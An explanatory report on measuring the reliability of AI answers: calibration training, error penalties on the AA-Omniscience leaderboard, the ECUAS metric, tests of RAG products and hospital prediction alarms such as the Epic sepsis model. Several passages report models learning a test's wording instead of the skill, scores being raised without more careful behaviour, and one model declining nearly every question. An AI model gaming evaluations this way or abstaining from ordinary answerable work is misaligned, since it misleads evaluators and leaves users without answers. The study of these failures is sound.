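After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was at chance, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. The new reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Outside the training data, its calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the right-or-wrong reward but still large enough to mislead someone who sets a confidence threshold based on the consequences of a wrong answer.

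Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from removing overconfidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a constant confidence of 62% would have scored about 0.235. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the stated confidence became informative. However, the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers separated right from wrong answers on HotpotQA slightly better than the new method's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. On the other datasets, its AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the new method.

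A low calibration error can hide a loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained one variant of the model on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty. Outside mathematics, this variant had the lowest calibration error, 0.18, but also the lowest accuracy of the three compared here, 43.8%. The variant without that step had an error of 0.25 and an accuracy of 50.9%, and the model trained with the ordinary reward had an accuracy of 52.5%.

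Training can produce the constant confidence that scores well on calibration error. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to state better confidence figures, using a different method from that of Damani and colleagues. In two of three runs, the model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Its Brier score improved because it had been far too confident, but users could no longer tell from the figure which answers to trust. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which stated 14 different confidence values.

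The later *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward, subtracting the Brier score from the reward for a right answer, and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Such training makes an external confidence threshold more useful, but doesn't by itself ensure that the model will decline to answer when its confidence is low.

### Objections to error penalties

To penalize wrong answers, benchmark writers have to choose the size of the penalty, but they rarely know how much harm a mistake will do. Their choice can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose one model gets 80% of questions right and 20% wrong, and another gets 68% right and 2% wrong and declines the rest. With a penalty of 0.5 per wrong answer, the first model leads by 0.70 to 0.67. With a penalty of 2, the second leads by 0.64 to 0.40.

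Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from a wrong answer varies, and recommend testing each model at several penalties. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers could then calculate a score for their own penalty, as with the two OpenAI models above. But those scores would describe only how the model behaved under the benchmark's prompt. A model that responds to stated penalties might do better if told the reader's penalty. When the penalty isn't known until the model is used, a calibrated confidence figure is more flexible than a fixed decision to answer or abstain.

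Models may also learn the test's wording instead of the skill. Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds, using the rule at 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. At 75%, it answered 1%, but adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised this to more than 93%, even though the rule was still in the prompt. Training on four thresholds made the model respond more sensibly to the threshold it was given, but with the same request it still answered 93% of the questions.

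A benchmark that always describes penalties in the same sentence would therefore encourage developers to tune models in ways that raise scores without making the models more careful. Evaluators can vary the wording and keep some thresholds out of the published examples. Moon also recommends reporting whether a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers, as well as how often it abstains.

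Even an accurate score under a stated grading rule may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, because few users include a penalty in their questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with no stated rule have an advantage here. This is less of a problem for a company, which can state the penalty for errors in its assistant's system prompt and test the assistant with that exact prompt.

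Finally, users may dislike a model that often declines to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their ratings makes the model favour such answers, so developers would still face pressure towards confident answers even if benchmarks changed. Ravikumar also calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient.

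How much users lose when a model abstains depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been right. When prompted to guess on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so its abstentions had withheld about one right answer for every ten wrong ones. Abstaining at that ratio serves a customer asking about a refund well, though perhaps not someone trying to remember the name of a film.

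Models can also abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues simply told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions. An assistant that declined so often would save the company nothing. An error penalty discourages this, because declining a question with a 90% chance of success gives up 0.7 points on average at k = 2. But it gives no credit for hedged answers, such as "I think it's Tuesday, but check the website". Kalai and colleagues concede that marking replies only as right, wrong or abstained leaves these out.

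## A public leaderboard that deducts points for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to penalize errors, and one well-known leaderboard has done so since November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the leaderboard, similarly criticizes grading that rewards guesses. The company, which tests AI models and publishes the results, uses an error penalty of 1. Readers can also use its published figures to work out the ranking under other penalties.

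### Questions, grades and three measures

The original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program running on GPT-5 wrote short factual questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard. A model's error rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore a poor guide to how often it errs on everyday questions.

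The models answer from memory, without documents or a search tool. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't give the size of the penalty. Another model then grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

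With N questions, of which the model gets c right and w wrong, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / N

net score = 100 · (c − w) / N

hallucination rate = w / (N − c)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among the answers it gave. At launch, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Excluding partly right answers, 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. The answers they gave were therefore about equally unreliable, although Haiku declined far more often.

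A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. A later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably declined nearly all the questions.

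### From 4.8 to 54 in a year

Only three models had a net score above zero at launch. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The table shows some of the later leaders. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Period | Leading model | Net score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% |
| Soon after launch | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 40% |
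| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% |
| Version 1.1, from October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% |

The leaders improved in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took first place mainly because it was more accurate. It gave more wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro's successor, which leads in Artificial Analysis' figures from early 2026, was about as accurate but gave just over half as many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was then ten points more accurate without giving more wrong answers. It scored 40 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it at its release in June, and 43 in Artificial Analysis' later figures. GPT-6 Astra led with 44 shortly before the benchmark changed.

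Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains the change to version 1.1. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it, so the rise to 54 doesn't come from easier questions. But the two versions are not directly comparable, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the new set (46) than on the old one (43). The grader has also changed since launch, from a Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna.

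Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, puts Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Fable 5.1 third with 46. The choice of the 3,000 questions in the set gives Fable's net score a standard error of about 1.5 points. The order of those two could therefore be due to chance, but Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable is too large to be. Jackson and colleagues had found that scores barely changed when a model answered the same questions ten times, but that test measures randomness in the replies, not the effect of choosing other questions.

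### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private. If developers trained their models on the published sample, those models should do better on it than on the private questions. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of 86 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991. The public scores averaged 0.2 points lower, so the models as a group had no advantage on the public questions.

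This comparison is weak evidence about training on leaked questions, because the company had just removed the questions it published in 2025 and compared the new sets at launch, before developers had much chance to train on the new public sample. The result is more useful as a baseline. If a model released next year does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, training on the public sample is a likely reason.

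A high correlation can also hide an advantage for a single model. If the 86 scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, then even with a correlation of 0.991, scores typically differ from the trend by more than three points, which is larger than the gap between second and third place. Jackson and colleagues also chose the original public sample so that models' results on it would match those on the full set. If the company chose the new sample the same way, part of the agreement comes from that choice.

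Even perfect agreement couldn't show that the scores carry over to real work, because the two sets share the same subjects, style and kind of source. A developer could raise both scores equally by training a model on thousands of similar questions or teaching it to decline questions in this style. The questions are all in English and come largely from sources in English-speaking countries, so the private half would share any resulting bias.

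### The same results under other penalties

The leaderboard gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If c is the share of right answers, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right, and its net score of 46 means that about 22% are wrong. These are their points per 100 questions under three error penalties:

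| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 40 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon when wrong answers carry no penalty, because it answers more questions correctly, whether through knowledge or guessing. Carbon scores higher under the leaderboard's own penalty of 1. At a penalty of 4, Fable would score higher if it refused every question.

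The order flips where Fable's extra right answers exactly pay for its extra wrong ones:

penalty = (68.0 − 58.6) / (22.0 − 4.6) ≈ 0.54

Because the published figures are rounded, this point could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.6. Jackson and colleagues mention 0.5 as a possible milder penalty for a future version. At that penalty, Fable would score 57 and Carbon 56, which is practically a tie. The costs of the company with the support assistant imply a penalty of 2, at which Carbon leads by 49 to 24, at least on questions like these.

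A still higher penalty might favour a third model. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. Even if its net score were just below the third-place score, the penalty would have to be about 4 for it to overtake Carbon.

A new model can also look unchanged at one penalty and worse at another. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the old questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net scores were level. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, the same increase as for right answers. At a penalty of 4, Fable 5.1 would score about five points lower than Fable 5.

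These calculations assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, as the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments nearly did.

The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, uses accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience instead of the net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that refused every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that attempted every question and got half of them right.

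Oddly, the combination can also give a model practically no credit for improving. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it now declines, and made no new mistakes. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 68.8% to 71.0%, because the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Its contribution to the index would stay at about 8.4 points.

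### Scoring answers and confidence together

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered, but not how sure it was. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of metrics for systems that give both an answer and a confidence score. The name stands for expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, and lower values are better.

The construction starts with one user who can accept or reject an answer. The user's loss is 0 for accepting a right answer, 1 for accepting a wrong one, and γ for rejecting any answer, where γ is between 0 and 1. An error penalty of k corresponds to γ = 1/(k + 1), so a penalty of 4 gives γ = 0.2. The support company pays 1 euro for a check and 3 euros for a mistake, so its γ is one third.

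If the system's confidence q is accurate, accepting the answer has an expected loss of 1 − q. The user should therefore accept when 1 − q is at most γ and reject otherwise. The metric records the actual loss from this decision, which is γ for rejecting an answer, 0 for accepting a right one and 1 for accepting a wrong one.

Since benchmark writers rarely know γ, Estienne and colleagues add up the cost over all its values, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, and scale the result so that an answer with zero confidence costs 1. The choice of n decides which users count most. With n = 1, every γ has the same weight. With n = 0, the weight is greatest where γ is small, meaning where rejection is cheap compared with a mistake. For free-text answers, with a very large number of possible replies, the costs are:

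| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | (1 − q)² | 1 + q² |
| n = 0 | 1 − q | (1 − q) − ln(1 − q) |

A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 1.98 when n = 1 and 4.62 when n = 0. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 for high-stakes uses. As n grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate.

The final score is the average penalty over all answers. With n = 1, it equals the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence. It also equals one minus the average reward that Damani and colleagues used to train their model, so the same formula can serve for training and evaluation.

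### Why ECE and AUROC do not compare systems

ECE and AUROC compare a system's confidence with the marks its own answers receive. Estienne and colleagues argue that comparing the AUROCs of two systems that give different answers is like comparing results on two different datasets. One system may have the higher AUROC only because its mistakes are easier to spot.

Suppose one assistant gets 90 of 100 drafts right and gives all of them a confidence of 0.9. Another gets only 50 right, but gives its right answers a confidence of 1 and its wrong ones 0. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second has a perfect AUROC while the first is at chance. At the support company's prices, though, using the first assistant and sending every draft unchecked costs 30 euros for ten mistakes, while the second assistant needs 50 checks, which cost 50 euros. The first also has the better ECUAS with n = 1, at 0.19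 compared with 0.50.

Estienne and colleagues found similar conflicts on 455 TriviaQA questions. They marked the answers by hand because automatic marks were often wrong and greatly changed the rankings. These are three of their results:

| Model and source of confidence | Error rate | ECE | AUROC | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, answer probability | 25.1% | 0.164 | 0.923 | 0.484 | 0.382 |
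| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer probability | 6.4% | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence | 5.9% | 0.049 | 0.743 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

Qwen has the best AUROC, but it makes about four times as many mistakes as Gemini, and its penalty is more than twice that of Gemini with answer probability under either version of the metric. Gemini's stated confidence ranks first with n = 1 and last with n = 0, where a few confident mistakes weigh heavily. Gemini's error rate is 5.9%, so that last place depends on about 27 wrong answers and could change considerably with a slightly different set of questions.

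ECUAS still requires a choice of penalty, since choosing n means choosing which users matter. An average over many users can also rank assistants wrongly for one of them. If a mistake costs the support company 10 euros instead of 3, the assistant with 50 right answers becomes cheaper, at 50 euros against 100, although its ECUAS is still worse for both n = 0 and n = 1. A company that knows its costs should calculate with them. Estienne and colleagues add that the metric may not suit users who tune a threshold on labelled answers and don't need the confidence to be a true probability. For a public leaderboard, whose readers have different costs, ECUAS is more informative than AUROC and a separate accuracy figure.

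### A penalty test for products that search documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant passages to a model so that it doesn't answer from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three RAG products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, in August 2026. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they released their logs, and their company's product didn't come first.

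Do Rosario and colleagues asked each product 1,000 factual questions three times and gave every product the same 1,000 documents. A panel of three language models graded the answers without being shown which product had written them. The main score deducted 4 points for each wrong answer. The researchers did not tell the products about this rule because they wanted to measure how the products normally behave.

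The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 questions. A product was supposed to decline these questions, and any answer counted as wrong, even if it was factually correct. Scores in the table are points per question.

| System | Right | Declined | Answered without support in the documents | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
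| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

When the products answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. They differed mainly in when they declined to answer. Google's product had the highest accuracy because it answered nearly everything, but it fell behind OpenAI's once the leaderboard deducted points for errors. The gap between those two at a penalty of 4 narrowly missed statistical significance, and the gap between Google and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance.

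Much of the reordering comes from the rule for the 18 questions. Google's product gave 33 answers to them that were factually right but counted as wrong, compared with six for each of the others. If those answers counted as right, Google would lead OpenAI at a penalty of 1, 0.938 to 0.929, and trail it only slightly at a penalty of 4, 0.848 to 0.872. Google would also stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of 9. OpenAI therefore leads at every penalty tested only if unsupported right answers count as mistakes.

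That treatment suits the support company. A model that learned the company's prices during training may know only the old ones, so the company wants an answer from the current help page or none at all. The treatment is too strict for someone who only wants to know a public fact. The expectation of do Rosario and colleagues is that products that always answer would invent things when the documents are private, but they didn't test this.

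The products also had different instructions. OpenAI's and Google's had instructions to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's platform had no place to enter one. CustomGPT.ai still declined most often, usually when its search had found nothing. Its wrong answers almost always cited a source, so a citation was no sign that an answer was right.

### Whether closed-book scores carry over to search

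AA-Omniscience tests memory, so its relevance to a product with search is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with search still needs knowledge, because it has to interpret a question correctly before it can search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that interprets "MCP" as "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and searches for the wrong thing. A model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge should also be better at judging when to search. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source tests them by giving the models a search tool.

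Do Rosario and colleagues tested OpenAI's product, which ran on GPT-5.4, and also asked GPT-5.4 the same questions without documents. On its own, the model got 28.6% right and about 55% wrong, for a score of −1.93 at a penalty of 4. With the documents, about 2% of its answers were wrong. The error rate without documents therefore doesn't predict the error rate with search, at least when the documents contain nearly all the answers, as they did here.

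GPT-5.4's tendency to guess didn't carry over to OpenAI's product either. Without documents, the model attempted 84% of the questions. In the product, it attempted only 22% of the 18 questions that the documents couldn't answer. The comparison is rough because those 18 questions may be unusual and the prompts differed, but it suggests that the product's instructions and search results affect abstention as much as the model does.

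None of this shows whether models would rank the same with search as without it, which would require testing many models both ways. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to AI models, reports a conflict between AA-Omniscience and a test in which models summarize a supplied document. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second on AA-Omniscience among the models CodingFleet compared, but 12.0% of its summaries contained unsupported claims, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini. This is one example from a vendor's blog, and the summarization test did not require models to search for documents.

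The support company can use AA-Omniscience to find models that decline when they don't know, but it has to test the complete product on its own help pages. Its planned test set includes 150 questions that the help pages can't answer. If the product answers about 20% of them, the 95% interval will run from roughly 14% to 26%, compared with 13% to 35% for OpenAI's product in the August test. The company should score those answers with its own penalty of 2 and decide beforehand whether a right answer without a source counts as a mistake.

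## A hospital sepsis alarm tested outside its developer's data

Anyone can compare the published AA-Omniscience scores, but hospitals that buy prediction software may have only the developer's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly start using sepsis alarms without testing them on their own patients.

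The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which shows how far a reported score can be from performance in use. No leaderboard was involved, so competition for rank can't explain the gap.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from the patient's record, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and medication, and converts the sum into a risk score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between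 0.76 and 0.83.

### The Michigan study

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019 and an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Admissions | 38,455 (27,697 patients) |
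| Admissions with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| AUROC | 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64) |
| Admissions flagged | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 843 (33%) |
| Precision (share of flagged admissions with sepsis) | 12% |

The alarm missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis. Only 183 had not received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. The hospital would have had to respond to 38 flagged admissions for each of those 183 patients.

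### Why the two results differ

The patients in the outside tests differed from those in the developer's data. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This is probably because people who are very ill from other causes also have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests, so their scores overlap with those of septic patients. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), external tests of the first model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Those tests also used different methods, so differences between patients account for only part of that range.

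The definition of sepsis also changed. This definition determines which predictions count as correct, as a grader does for a language model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians overlook some cases. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. The Michigan team instead used surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or diagnosis codes combined with physical signs of inflammation and organ failure. Singh criticized Epic's definition as imprecise and not very meaningful to hospitals and patients, but he did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis.

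Many alerts came too late to help. The first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics can raise the score. When the record later confirms sepsis, a retrospective test may count the high score as a success, though it added nothing to what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team removed such late scores, and Singh says this and the change of definition caused the drop to 0.63.

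A later study by Kamran and colleagues directly examined the timing of predictions in 77,582 patients. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and lower for those made before the first sign of treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says the tool could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

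Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found the same problem in two county emergency departments. Of 7,183 encounters with an alert, 2,253 involved sepsis at some point, a precision of 31%. When they counted only sepsis within six hours, precision was 7.6% and the alarm caught 14.7% of cases. The median warning time was zero minutes, so half the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

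*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) concludes from problems of this kind that, as a general rule, evaluators should report the stage of care at which a model made its predictions and which of its inputs came from decisions clinicians had already made. Otherwise a hospital may expect the same accuracy at an earlier stage, before those inputs exist.

Alarm fatigue adds to the gap, because staff who get many false alarms start to ignore all alarms. At Michigan, the threshold of 6 would have flagged about 22 admissions a day, of which 19 did not involve sepsis. If staff ignored every second alert, the alarm would have caught about 17% of cases instead of 33%. The Michigan team counted alerts but did not observe how staff responded, so the size of this effect is unknown.

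### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings, saying that the study used a hypothetical set-up and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before they switch the model on. Epic said the threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a sample of about 11,500 patients in which mortality fell by 4%.

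A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it can only add to the 67% of cases that the alarm already missed. Changing the threshold can't improve the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Local tuning that changes the model's weights could improve it, and Epic later built this into the revised version. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger than the one about thresholds, because finding even a few overlooked cases may justify many false alarms, depending on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case.

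### Net benefit

Net benefit puts that comparison into one number. Let p be the risk at which a clinician would just be willing to act. At that risk, the expected gain from acting on a real case equals the expected harm from acting on a false one:

p × gain = (1 − p) × harm

The harm of one false positive is therefore p/(1 − p) times the gain from one true positive. With N patients, this gives:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) · p / (1 − p)

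A clinician who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary evaluations for each case found, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a case. The support company's costs fit the same formula, with p equal to one third.

At Michigan, the alarm produced 843 true positives and 6,128 false positives. For p = 10%, its net benefit is 0.0219 − 0.1594/9, or 0.0042. The table gives the results per 1,000 admissions. "Treating" means doing whatever the alert is supposed to trigger, such as a bedside evaluation.

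| Policy | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the alarm | 13.5 | 4.2 |
| Treat everyone | 17.2 | −37.4 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

If clinicians would evaluate any patient with at least a 5% risk of sepsis, evaluating everyone is better than following the alarm. If their threshold is 10%, following the alarm is better than evaluating everyone or no one, and its benefit equals finding about four cases per 1,000 admissions without any false alarms.

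The alarm beats both simple policies only when p is between 5.4% and 12.1%. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of the patients it did not flag and 12.1% of those it flagged. Anyone who would act at a risk below 5.4% therefore does better by evaluating everyone, and anyone who requires a risk above 12.1% does better by evaluating no one. Choosing a different alert threshold for each p might widen this range somewhat.

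This calculation counts all 843 cases as true positives, including the 660 in which patients received timely antibiotics anyway. If only the other 183 count, the net benefit per 1,000 admissions falls to −3.6 at p = 5% and −12.9 at p = 10%, and the hospital would be better off without the alarm. This second count is strict, because an alert could also speed up treatment that would have been on time without it. The true benefit probably lies between the two results, but the study's published totals don't show where.

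### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and Epic's customers train it on their own past patients before using it. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems after it went live. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

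| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the alarm was right | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Net benefit per 1,000 at p = 10% | 6 | 26 | 15 | 6 |

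The new version is better. On the same encounters, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. The small drop from the second row to the third indicates that the new version depends much less on what clinicians have already done.

The alarm's AUROC is highest at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, but its net benefit there is among the lowest because few patients have sepsis. In Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common, the alarm has a lower AUROC but four times the net benefit.

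The AUROCs in the table are for whole hospital stays, so an alert counts as correct however long before the sepsis it came. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Over twelve hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

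The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. Without one, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

Staff at all four sites could see the alerts, which may have inflated the results. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which then help classify the patient as septic and the alert as correct. But if clinicians miss a septic patient, an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version went live, and that the sites had used the old alarm before. Both facts make a large distortion less likely.

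Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that the new version's discrimination, precision and warning time still varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. They also warned that its many false positives may limit its usefulness unless hospitals choose the threshold carefully.

### From a test score to use on a ward

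Beyond the developer's score, five kinds of evidence can help show how well an alarm works in a hospital: external validation, local recalibration, a silent trial, a controlled trial and monitoring after launch.

External validation tests the finished model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. It is inexpensive because it needs only past records, and the Michigan study shows how much it can reveal. The results can be misleading, though, because the records may include information that arrived after the model would have made its prediction.

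Local recalibration adjusts the scores or the threshold to a hospital's own patients. In the four-site study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, even after each site had trained the model on its own data. Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases at Michigan, and Michigan's would have produced many more false alarms at Emory. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), which studies AI agents that pass doubtful cases to doctors, also warns against using one hospital's thresholds at another.

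In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients, but their clinicians don't see its predictions. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would require surgery. They trained it on images of 1,643 kidneys, and it had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data.

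From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 kidneys while the doctors worked as usual. The AUROC was 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51, and blanking out one or the other raised it to at most 0.57. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUROC to about 0.85.

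The researchers had found this fix by experimenting on the trial's own data, so they needed to confirm it on new patients. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92. The model identified 97% to 99% of the obstructed kidneys, but it also flagged almost half of the healthy ones. The first version would have given doctors a warning for every infant, a fault that the original test did not reveal.

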